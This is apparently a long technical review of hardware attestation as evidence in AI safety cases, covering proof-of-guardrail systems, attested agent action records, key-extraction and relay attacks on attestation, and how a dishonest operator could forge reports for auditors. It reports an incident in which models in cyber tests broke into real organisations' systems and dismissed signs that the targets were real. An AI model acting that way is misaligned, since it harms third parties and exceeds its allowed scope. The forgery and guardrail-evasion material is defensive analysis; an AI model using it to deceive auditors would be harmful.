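Continuous attestation monitors the machine, while a customer may care more about one reply. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address developers who claim to use a guardrail but skip it or change it. Their system attaches a proof to a reply:

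1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail, its settings and a wrapper program into a trusted execution environment, and the hardware measures them together.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's *agent*, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. The agent stays private, and the hardware does not measure it.
3. When a user sends a request, the wrapper runs the agent and passes its inputs and outputs, and where relevant its use of tools, through the guardrail.
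4. The wrapper gets an attestation report that contains the measurement and a digest of the request and reply.

The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code, checks the signature and confirms that the digest matches the conversation. If server B's developer had bundled the filter threshold with the guardrail in this way, and left no means of changing it later, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would have changed the measurement, and customers could have noticed on the next reply.

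Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code, the attestation report and the reply, and the user's check detected all 210 alterations. These trials did not include attempts to get harmful content past the guardrail.

Guardrail checks and replies took between 25% and 38% longer on the protected server than on an ordinary one. Jin and colleagues give an average of 34%, although their four measurements average 30%. Producing the report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for a typical unprotected one, mainly because the whole guardrail environment has to fit in memory.

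Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise the result as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes. One of the two they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and a reply it wrongly approved would still come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until the agent's harmful replies get through. And if the wrapper has a security hole, the unmeasured agent might run commands inside the protected environment and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest keeping only prompts private, because prompts cannot execute anything.

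The experiments also depended on outside services, which ran both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard. The wrapper contacted these services over the internet, so the attestation report identified the code that requested Llama Guard's verdict but not the weights that produced it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust the services. A safety case that relied on the guardrail's measured error rate would need evidence that the service was still running the version that was tested.

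### Attested records of an agent's actions

A guardrail proof covers what an agent was prevented from doing, but an investigator may instead want to know what it did and who allowed it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from the *action evidence package*, a signed record of an agent's action, the person or policy that authorised it, and the outcome. The agent's own software writes this record, so if the operator has swapped the model or disabled a filter, the record can have a valid signature and still misrepresent the system.

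Sokolov proposes tying each record to a hardware attestation report. A TPM signs the machine's measurements together with a digest of the action's outcome and a new nonce from the verifier. Each part then settles a different question:

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Did someone authorise the action? | Action record and the authorisation policy |
| What was the outcome? | Action record |
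| Was the machine running the approved software and model? | Attestation report, if the machine measured the model |
| Does this record belong to that machine state? | The digest and nonce in the signed report |

The verifier classifies the action as *authorised*, *unauthorised* or *indeterminate*, and the platform as *attested*, *contested* or *expired*. An authorised action on a contested platform deserves the most attention, because the authorisation records are in order but the hardware measurements do not match.

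In a small experiment, Sokolov obtained all three platform verdicts: attested for the approved state, contested for a changed model measurement, and expired for a replayed report. The verifier also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine report. But the TPM was simulated in software, the action record was invented, and the "model measurement" was a placeholder value, not a digest of real weights. The experiment shows that the protocol can work, which is all Sokolov claims.

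He goes too far in claiming that a verifier could trace an output to an approved platform without taking the operator's word for any step. The verifier still relies on the operator's word for the outcome unless the machine measures the program that writes the record and somebody examines that program.

An investigator who later uses the record to rerun the model on the same input may get a different answer if the model's words were sampled at random. Sokolov notes that reproducing the original answer would require the machine to record the sampling settings and the state of its random number generator when the reply began, and to repeat the arithmetic exactly. His experiment did not test this.

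OpenAI's plan to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite lacks a link between a transcript and a set of weights, which a binding of this kind would provide. The binding would not show whether the agent had been running with the right permissions unless those were measured too.

### A wrong setting with the right digest

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its hacking tests had run with the wrong network settings. In the tests, models had to break into invented targets and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open without either company knowing. Across six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic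 reviewed, models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving the same kind of misconfiguration and the same testing company. In July it had mostly blamed operational failure, but after further experiments it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the targets were real. Attestation is relevant only to the network setting. The account of that setting comes from Anthropic, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) repeated it. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

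Suppose the test machines had produced attestation reports. Whether these exposed the mistake would have depended on what the machines measured and where the reference value came from:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone wrote the reference value from the requirement "no internet access" | The measurement does not match, and the test can be stopped before it starts |
| Someone copied the reference value from the machines as the testing company had set them up | The measurement matches, and the test goes ahead with the connection open |
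| A separate firewall controlled access, and nobody measured it | The attestation report contains nothing about the connection |

The second outcome seems quite likely, because both companies believed that the machines were isolated and would have had no reason to question a snapshot of them. Every signature would have been valid. A digest of the prompt would also have matched, since hashing a sentence about internet access does not test whether the sentence is true.

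Someone could have found the open connection by trying to use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks testing companies to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs. MITRE's list of permitted connections could also have triggered an alarm, if someone had written it from the requirement rather than from records of earlier runs.

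Attestation becomes useful once somebody has done that check. A testing company that runs one evaluation thousands of times cannot probe the environment at length before each run, but it could probe it thoroughly once, record the digest of the configuration, and start later runs only if their digests match. The result of the thorough check would then apply to those runs too, as long as the measurement included everything that controlled internet access.

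Wrong settings are common enough to matter. During a month-long freeze on changes in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its reinforcement learning environments for problems including misconfiguration, broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. A safety case that cites a matching configuration should therefore also record who approved the reference value, what requirement they based it on and how they tested it.

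The open connection also affects how to interpret the test scores. In one of the incidents, the model could not reach its intended target and looked for others. If such a run counts as a failure, the result is weak evidence of whether the model could have broken into the intended target, so a developer should not use it to support an inability argument.

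## When a valid signature does not prove what ran

An attestation report can be false even if the hardware measures every relevant setting and the auditor has a sound reference value for each one. The auditor believes the report because of its signature, and the signature is good evidence only under three assumptions:

- The signing key has never left the chip.
- The report comes from the machine that the auditor is talking to.
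- The manufacturer can withdraw trust from a compromised chip before anyone relies on its reports.

Since October 2025, researchers have shown that each assumption can fail for hardware or software already in use.

### TEE.fail: signing keys from up-to-date servers

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) reported extracting signing keys from Intel servers. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, and they think a hobbyist could carry out the attack. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out, control of the operating system's kernel. These conditions keep out most strangers, but a server's operator already meets both.

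The team tested 5th-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier, but they worked only on machines with the older DDR4 memory.

On the Intel machines, the researchers recovered the key that certifies a machine's other signing keys. With it, they could sign TDX or SGX reports with any contents. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. A forged report could list an approved kernel, the right digest for the weights and a filter threshold of 0.5, even if the actual computer had no protection. Intel's service rated the machine that the key came from as "UpToDate", so even a verifier that required the latest security updates would have accepted the forgery.

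The AMD result was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not report recovering a VCEK, the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's design holds attestation keys in main memory, where this kind of attack can reach them. The AMD result still matters for attestation because a server's secret TLS key is also in the virtual machine's memory, and an attacker with a copy of that key could pose as the attested server from another computer.

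The attack also defeated attestation for NVIDIA GPUs without extracting a key from a GPU. A GPU signs its own report, but the verifier relies on the confidential virtual machine to show that the GPU is attached to that machine. Chuang and colleagues had forged the processor's report, so they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own. They ran two applications this way, including a front end for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation with no protection in place.

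### Why manufacturers exclude physical attacks

Intel replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the researchers told NVIDIA about the problem in June 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged it and was preparing a statement.

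Manufacturers don't exclude all physical attacks from their threat models. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues note in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that memory encryption is meant to stop passive physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and reading their contents. Manufacturers do exclude active tampering with a running machine. AMD has occasionally fixed flaws outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the Secure Processor that AMD considered out of scope. AMD still released firmware fixes on 2 December 2025, and the PLATFORM_INFO field in the attestation report shows whether a machine has them.

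Firmware cannot fix TEE.fail because the weakness is in the memory encryption built into the processor. Intel told the researchers that it could not change this encryption with an update. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel advised relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

This policy makes sense for the customer the manufacturers had in mind, a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and worries about other tenants or a dishonest administrator working remotely. But in a safety case, the relying party may be an auditor, and the developer under examination may control physical access to the servers. The auditor then depends on the developer for the protection that the manufacturers leave out.

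### Root secrets of first-generation SEV-SNP chips

AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, code-named Milan, were the first to support SEV-SNP. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered the root seed of one of these chips, the secret from which it derives every VCEK. They needed full control of the server's software and had to be able to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, which an administrator can often do remotely through the management controller. They needed no physical access or special equipment. Other researchers extracted root seeds from these chips in 2021, but they needed physical access.

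The recovery breaks the link between keys and firmware versions. A Milan chip hashes its root seed repeatedly to produce a series of seeds, one for each security version from 255 down to 0. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, a stolen seed normally gives an attacker the keys for that version and older ones only. An attacker with the root seed can compute the whole series:

| What the attacker has | Reports the attacker can forge | Effect of requiring version 6 |
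|---|---|---|
| Seed for version 5 | Version 5 and below | Shuts the attacker out |
| Seed for version 6 | Version 6 and below | None, until the verifier requires version 7 |
| Root seed | Every version | None, however high the minimum |

Shen and Qin write that they could forge reports even for firmware that AMD has not released yet.

Each chip has its own root seed, so a forged report still carries the identity of the chip that the seed came from. A verifier could reject that chip if it knew about the theft, but it cannot tell from a report whether someone has copied the seed. An auditor who cannot rule out misuse by a Milan server's past or present administrators should probably reject attestation from the whole generation. AMD's VLEK, the alternative key for cloud providers, would not clearly help, because the chip receives it over a channel that the VCEK protects.

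In January 2026, Shen and Qin reported to AMD a way to run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls this a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is not possible on firmware from that fix onwards. In April, Shen and Qin reported recovering the root seed. AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert did not think any action was necessary, because an attacker would first have to carry out the attack reported in January.

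That reply is unconvincing because operators can go back to the old firmware. Shen and Qin found that Milan chips do not block old versions of the relevant firmware, and AMD cannot change the permanent start-up code that accepts them. The 2021 fix relied on versioned keys, so an attacker who downgraded the machine would get only the old version's key. Recovering the root seed removes that protection. An operator can downgrade a server, copy the seed, reinstall the current firmware and forge reports from then on.

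The published demonstration covers only Milan. Shen and Qin found that the newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that prevents the first part of the attack.

### How long it takes to withdraw trust

If a flaw is in firmware that the manufacturer can replace, versioned attestation works roughly as intended, though slowly. One example is CVE-2024-56161, a flaw that could let an administrator load malicious microcode on several generations of EPYC processors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025) gives the dates:

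| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google's researchers report the flaw | 0 |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD has a fix | 83 |
| 3 February 2025 | The flaw becomes public | 131 |

AMD says that once the fix is installed, a confidential virtual machine can confirm through its attestation report that the mitigation is active. For the first 83 days, however, a verifier had no fix to require, and an outside auditor probably would not have known to require it until February. The delay before disclosure was meant to let operators install the fix before attackers learned of the flaw, but it assumes that the operators are not attackers themselves.

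Verifiers can't wait for a new version to fix TEE.fail, so the remaining option is to revoke individual machines. Sakurai points out that somebody first has to report the compromise to the manufacturer, which may then take time to act. An operator that has secretly copied a key from its own server has no reason to report the compromise.

A stolen key also casts doubt on reports dated before the theft. Suppose the developer in the invented example kept server A's March report in its files and shows it to an auditor in September. If the developer extracted the server's key in August, it could have written the "March" report then. A nonce would not help if the developer chose it. The auditor can prevent this by collecting the report in March, or by having the developer enter the report's digest in a transparency log at the time of the test.

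### How a genuine report can come from the wrong machine

An attacker can also use a *relay attack* to deceive an auditor with a genuine report. Suppose the auditor tries to connect to server B but reaches another machine, M, which runs untested software. M forwards the auditor's nonce to server B, which returns a fresh report with a valid signature, and M passes the report on. The auditor finds nothing wrong with the report, then sends its test prompts to M.

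Putting a digest of the server's public TLS key in REPORT_DATA is meant to prevent this. The protection fails if someone copies the matching private key, even if the attestation key is safe.

Many products request the report during the TLS *handshake*, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. This saves time, but the key that will encrypt the application's data does not exist yet, so the server cannot include anything derived from it in the report. Only values from earlier in the handshake link the report to the application data sent later.

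*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analyzes seven ways to make that link using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. ProVerif found relay attacks against all seven. Four of the designs put a single value in the report: one of two nonces from the client, a value derived early in the handshake, or the server's public key. The other three combine these values.

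An attacker can relay a report that contains only a nonce without stealing a key, because nothing in the report identifies the connection. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) states that designs that include the server's public key fail if the server's private key leaks.

Ordinary TLS also fails if a server's private key leaks, but Sardar argues that attestation should add protection beyond TLS, and that a design that fails under the same condition gives users a false sense of security. Such leaks are realistic. TEE.fail recovered keys of this kind from an AMD virtual machine, and a leak doesn't always require physical access. Sardar and colleagues cite CVE-2025-62626, a fault that made some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. A program that built its TLS key from those numbers might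 have had a guessable key, though Sardar and colleagues do not claim that this happened in any attested TLS product.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

CVE-2026-33697 is a vulnerability in Cocos AI, software for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines. According to the entry's title, the attack uses "extracted ephemeral TLS keys". The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar's team reported it in October 2025, the vendor acknowledged it in December, and the entry appeared in March 2026.

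The analysis also covered Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, and Meta's private AI processing. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system without using formal methods and did not find the relay attack. In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered both implementations vulnerable. Another vendor, Privasys, archived its handshake-based versions that month and moved to attestation after the handshake.

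Some of the related security advisories describe simpler mistakes. One version of Cocos AI could accept an AMD report with an empty REPORT_DATA field, so nothing connected the report to the session. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1, and fixing it requires a change to the program but not a new protocol.

Sardar and colleagues compare these scores with those of hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is misleading for TEE.fail, which has no score because it has no CVE entry. The manufacturers' decision to exclude physical attacks doesn't make TEE.fail less serious for someone who distrusts the operator.

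### The dispute at the IETF

The IETF has not settled how to combine attestation with TLS. In July 2026, one handshake-based draft was withdrawn after the relay attacks became known, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived a trial implementation. A successor draft changes the value in the report and adds a second attestation after the handshake.

Sardar and colleagues argue that the successor's first report is still open to relay because it does not depend on a secret shared by the two ends. They concede that the second attestation may prevent the attack, but in that case they see no reason to keep the first. Their recommendation warrants some care because their document is an individual submission, not an agreed IETF position, and Sardar is also an author of a competing draft that attests only after the handshake. The underlying proofs are better supported,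 since a peer-reviewed conference accepted the paper and Sardar and colleagues report that several IETF participants reproduced the results.

Attestation after the handshake works because both ends then share the key that encrypts their data. The server derives a value from that key and includes it in the report. If M relays the auditor's request to server B, B's report will contain a value from B's connection with M, while the auditor will expect one from its own connection. The values differ, so the auditor rejects the report, even if M has a copy of B's TLS key.

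*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a way to keep the speed advantage. The client holds back its data while it checks a report about the server's share of the key exchange, and drops the data unsent if the check fails. This protects the client from sending prompts too early, but the report covers only the server's half of the exchange, and Sardar and colleagues consider a shared secret necessary.

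### Is attestation itself at fault?

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) objects to headlines that called confidential computing's core trust mechanism broken. He argues that the relayed report is genuine, the chip that signed it works correctly, and the fault is in protocols that do not tie the report to the connection. He is a vice president at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

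He is right about where the fault lies, and the distinction affects the remedy, because a software update can replace a protocol but not a processor's memory encryption. The distinction makes no difference to an auditor who has already tested the wrong machine. The auditor needs evidence about the machine that answered, and a genuine report about another machine doesn't provide it.

Van Lare recommends attesting first and creating the connection afterwards:

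1. A service checks each machine's attestation report before any session exists.
2. It gives a secret only to machines that pass.
3. The machines use that secret to authenticate a private connection.

A machine without the secret cannot pose as an attested one, but an unattested machine could obtain the secret, contrary to Van Lare's claim that only a genuinely attested machine could ever hold it. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from one machine in the Secret Network, a blockchain system whose machines all share a master key, and used the extracted key to obtain the master key. An attacker could steal a secret shared by a whole fleet in the same way. The design also relies on the operator of the service in step 1, who could give the secret to an unapproved machine.

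### Proof of where a machine is

An attestation report identifies a chip but not the building it is in or the company that controls it. Rezabek and colleagues addressed this in October 2025 with *Data Center Execution Assurance* (DCEA), which adds a report from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. The verifier compares the measurements in the TPM's report with those in the processor's report. If they match, and the TPM belongs to the provider, the verifier can conclude that the virtual machine is running in one of the provider's data centres. Without this comparison, an attacker could combine a processor report from one computer with a TPM report from another.

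The researchers built DCEA on Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud. It does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the extendable runtime registers that the comparison uses.

Other methods rely on a list of chips. A forged report still identifies the chip whose key the attacker stole, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip. A verifier that accepts only chips in guarded buildings will therefore reject a report forged with a key from someone's basement. The methods differ mainly in who signs the list:

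| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Processors covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD only |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Any chip in their shared registry |

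*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) puts Intel's ownership endorsements into the manifest format that firmware makers use for reference values. Sakurai's TEE Anchor needs no TPM and added about 5 milliseconds to verification on Intel machines. The organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

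The Proof of Cloud Alliance is separate from DCEA, despite the title of Rezabek and colleagues' paper. The Alliance's evidence can include tamper-evident radio tags and members witnessing a machine's registration in person. Sakurai considers this costly and prefers to let each organisation certify its own machines. Self-certification is cheaper but removes the independent witness, whom an auditor may need most.

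Sakurai also argues that proof of location counters relay attacks. In a well-designed protocol, a relay requires a stolen key, stealing the key requires physical access, and a guarded data centre prevents that access. The second step is the weak one, because a key can also leak through programming errors, which Sakurai excludes from the analysis. The Zen 5 random-number fault is an example of how a key could become guessable even in a well-guarded building.

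Knowing which organisation holds a machine also does not show which machine it is. In a *diversion attack*, an attacker redirects the connection to a second machine with identical measurements. Sakurai considers this harmless if both machines are physically safe. In a safety case, the attack could still matter if the machines differ in something the hardware did not measure, such as a filter threshold that an engineer changed after start-up.

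### What each remedy leaves open

A remedy can be effective against an intruder and useless against the machine's owner:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Who could still deceive the relying party |
|---|---|---|
| An independent party has custody of the machines | The operator tampering with the hardware | The custodian, or a previous owner who kept a copy of a key |
| Proof of data-centre location | Forgeries from machines outside the listed sites | The organisation that runs the site and signs the list |
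| Binding the report to the connection after the handshake | Relaying another machine's report | Anyone with a stolen attestation key |
| Reports from two vendors' chips | Forgery with only one vendor's key | An operator who can break both chips |

Custody has to start early, because somebody could extract a key in the supply chain. Sakurai suggests that an organisation reset its machines' attestation data when it installs them, in case this has happened. Intel's SGX allows such a reset, but the root seed of a Milan chip is part of the hardware, so a previous owner's copy would probably remain useful. An independent custodian also has to restrict remote administration of Milan servers, because an attacker can steal the seed without entering the building.

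A second attestation report adds assurance only if the verifier can confirm that both reports come from the same machine. In TEE.fail, a computer passed both Intel and NVIDIA attestation after the researchers had stolen only an Intel key. Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust would therefore offer more protection if the verifier also checked that both reports came from the same machine.

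TPMs have had flaws of their own, including one that attackers could exploit without physical access, and Sakurai counts this against TPM-based methods. Such a flaw would be a serious problem only for a verifier that accepted either the TPM's report or the processor's report alone. If the verifier requires both, a broken TPM removes the proof of location but leaves the processor's report as strong as before, as Rezabek and colleagues point out.

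### An operator with a reason to deceive

DCEA treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider that tampered with a customer's server would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. That is plausible for a provider with many customers and no stake in one customer's test results. It is less plausible if the AI developer owns the data centre, or if the cloud provider develops the model itself, as Google does.

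Suppose the developer in the invented example owns server B, which has an Intel processor affected by TEE.fail. The developer wants to hide the raised filter threshold, so it extracts the server's key and writes its own reports. An auditor's checks would probably go as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Pass, because the key is genuine |
| Minimum security version | Pass, because the certificate shows an up-to-date machine |
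| Fresh nonce | Pass, because the developer can sign a new report at any time |
| Binding to the connection | Pass, because the developer can put any value in the report |
| Owner's list of chips | Pass, because the developer is the owner |
| NVIDIA GPU report | Pass, if the developer presents one from another computer |
| Report from a separate chip, tied to server B | Fail, unless the developer has broken that chip too |
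| Inspection of server B by an outsider | Depends on whether the inspector finds signs of tampering |

The developer's staff would have to carry out the deception and keep it secret. They would also have to repeat the extraction after each update to the machine's security version, because the attestation keys change with it. On a Milan server, they would need to do this only once.

To guard against this adversary, an auditor needs somebody independent to control or inspect the hardware. Inspectors could watch the operator reset the server's attestation data, then record the chip's identifier, seal the case and return unannounced to check the seal. They would have to do this for every machine whose reports the safety case relies on, or keep a list of approved chips and have customers' software refuse all others. In the longer term, Flashbots, a research organisation that uses confidential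 virtual machines for blockchain services, looks to projects such as FlexHEG, which aims to build physically secure hardware for AI in the cloud. Until such hardware is available, an auditor who has never had independent access to a developer's own servers still relies partly on the developer's word.

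## How attestation differs between hardware vendors

A company that serves one model from both AMD and Intel processors will have two kinds of attestation report for it. Both reports can be valid and recent but support different claims, because each manufacturer chose what and when to measure and how to report the results. Large models also run on GPUs or other accelerators, which need their own reports.

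### Five platforms compared

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines, as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do. AWS Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines on Amazon's cloud servers. VBIOS is the firmware that starts a GPU.

| Platform | What it measures, and when | Report format | Root key | Who can check it | How outdated firmware shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
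| Intel TDX | Initial contents of the virtual machine at launch; four registers that software can extend later | Intel's binary "quote" | Intel's | Anyone with Intel's certificates and version lists | Status such as "OutOfDate", from Intel's list |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial contents of the virtual machine, at launch only | AMD's binary report | AMD's | Anyone with AMD's certificates | Security versions; the verifier sets the minimum |
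| Arm CCA | Initial contents of the virtual machine at launch; four registers that software can extend later | Entity Attestation Token in two linked parts, for the platform and the virtual machine | The chip maker's, since Arm licenses the design to others | Anyone with the chip maker's endorsements | Digests of the firmware components, for comparison with reference values |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image at launch; further registers that software can extend | Signed CBOR document | Amazon's | Anyone with Amazon's root certificate | No entry for it; Amazon maintains the firmware |
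| NVIDIA GPU | VBIOS, driver and hardware state, reported on request | Signed list of measurements | NVIDIA's | NVIDIA's service, or a local verifier that uses NVIDIA's reference values | Driver and VBIOS versions; the verifier sets the minimum |

Suppose an engineer replaces the filter program on a running server. On TDX or Arm CCA, software in the virtual machine can extend a register with the new program's digest, and the next report will include the change. On SEV-SNP, recording the change requires a virtual TPM.

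The platforms also differ in who decides whether firmware is too old. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) lists what a verifier can report about an Intel machine: a status, the date of the security level it has reached, and the Intel advisories that explain the status. An AMD report contains version numbers, which the verifier has to judge. Amazon's customers depend on Amazon to keep the firmware current. A safety case that requires "up-to-date firmware" on all three would rely on the judgement of Intel, the verifier and Amazon respectively.

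Intel and AMD machines also sign their reports differently. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a TDX virtual machine gets an unsigned report from the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines. The virtual machine passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a signing program elsewhere on the host, which signs it with a key that Intel has certified. On AMD machines, the Secure Processor both produces and signs the report. Intel's process has an extra step, but it gives the auditor a digest of the TDX module itself, whereas AMD's gives only version numbers for the Secure Processor's firmware.

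An auditor cannot assume that other accelerators work like NVIDIA's. The processor's report does not identify the firmware inside an AMD GPU, a Google TPU or one of Amazon's Trainium chips. Spina and colleagues kept the GPU guidance in their MITRE draft optional because the designs vary by vendor and are still changing. Before a safety case relies on one of these chips, the auditor should ask the vendor whether the chip signs its own report, who publishes the reference values, and whether an outsider can check the report without the vendor's help. If the chip does not sign a report, claims about its firmware will probably depend on the operator's records.

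### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs can produce attestation reports in their confidential mode. For Hopper, Schambach and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce.
2. The GPU signs a report that contains the nonce and its measurements. It derives the signing key when it starts, and an identity key embedded in the chip certifies that key.
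3. The verifier checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
4. It checks the signature on the report.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions.
6. It compares every measurement with the reference values.

Step 5 fetches the reference values for whichever firmware version the GPU reports, so old but genuine firmware can pass unless NVIDIA has withdrawn the values for that version or the relying party sets a minimum version.

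NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the entries in an attestation result, including whether the measurements and the nonce matched, whether the certificates are valid, whether debugging is enabled, and the driver and VBIOS versions. In version 1.0 of the format, NVIDIA's remote service could also list the individual measurements that did not match. Version 3.0 has no entry for this, so an auditor learns that a GPU failed but has less information about why. No version has an entry for the model's weights.

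It can be unclear what the entries measure, as a developer's question in the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* shows. The GPU signs these measurements, but much of the driver runs on the main processor, inside the virtual machine. An auditor who needs to identify the driver file should therefore check that the virtual machine's own measurements cover it.

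The verifier can be NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or a program that the customer runs. The customer's program still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation data. An IETF wiki page shows how anyone can download the reference values for NVIDIA's GPUs, network cards and switches. NVIDIA records the IP addresses and GPU identities of those who use its attestation service, according to its privacy notice, so it can learn which GPUs they are checking.

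The confidential mode that these reports require slows the GPU down. NVIDIA measured a throughput loss of 1% to 7.5% on its B300 GPUs, using a model with 397 billion weights. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35% to 63% on an H200, using a model with 8 billion weights. According to NVIDIA, submitting encrypted work slows mainly small pieces of work, which probably explains some of the difference. NVIDIA had also tuned newer software for this mode. An operator whose workload resembles the H200 test has a strong reason to leave the mode off, in which case the auditor gets no GPU report.

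### Joining nine reports from one server

With the processor's own report, a server with eight GPUs produces nine. Intel (2026) has a service, Trust Authority, that can handle them in a single request:

1. Software on the server collects the processor's report and the eight GPU reports.
2. Intel checks the processor's report and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA.
3. NVIDIA returns a signed result with an overall pass or fail and the details for each GPU.
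4. Intel checks the certificate on NVIDIA's result, includes the result in its own, and signs the whole.

If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result. NVIDIA describes a different arrangement, in which its own service checks both the processor's and the GPU's measurements. Both arrangements may exist, so the auditor needs to know which company checked which report.

An overall "pass" covers only the GPUs whose reports were submitted. If the operator of an eight-GPU server submits only seven reports, the result can still be a pass. Spina and colleagues therefore require the number of GPUs as well as the individual verdicts. An auditor should compare that number with the hardware in the safety case and check that all eight GPU identifiers are different, because eight reports from one GPU could otherwise look like a full server.

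#### A shared nonce

Someone also has to show that the nine reports belong together. Spina and colleagues propose deriving the GPUs' nonce from the values in the processor's report, so that the verifier can recompute it. Suppose the verifier's nonce is 318 and the digest of the server's TLS key is 204. Joining them gives 318204. The three-digit hash from the measured boot example takes the remainder after division by 997, so all eight GPUs should report 161. A GPU report made for a connection with the key digest 555 would contain 512, and the verifier would reject it.

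This prevents an operator from reusing a GPU report from last week or from another connection. It does not show where the GPU is, because any GPU that receives the nonce 161 will sign it. According to Intel's description of its service, the GPU can be in a remote server, provided that the driver runs on that server too. The verifier relies on the attested software in the virtual machine to pass the nonce only to the GPUs it uses.

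#### A nested report

The alternative is to put the GPU results inside the processor's report. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *DECENTRALIZED COMPUTE ON UNTRUSTED HARDWARE USING INTEL® TDX AND ENCRYPTED CVMs*, describe a network by the company Manifold Labs that rents computers from anonymous owners. About every 72 minutes, each machine has to attest again:

1. A checking node sends the machine a new nonce.
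2. The machine collects a signed NVIDIA report on its GPUs and adds a description of its hardware.
3. It places this package in the free-data field of its TDX report. The field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a digest, with the package sent separately.
4. Intel checks the TDX report, and Manifold Labs' key server checks the measurements and the NVIDIA report.

The processor's signature now covers the GPU results, so nobody can replace them afterwards. But the software in the virtual machine still selects which results to include. As with the shared nonce, the method works only if that software is trustworthy and the processor's key is secure.

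#### What goes wrong without a binding

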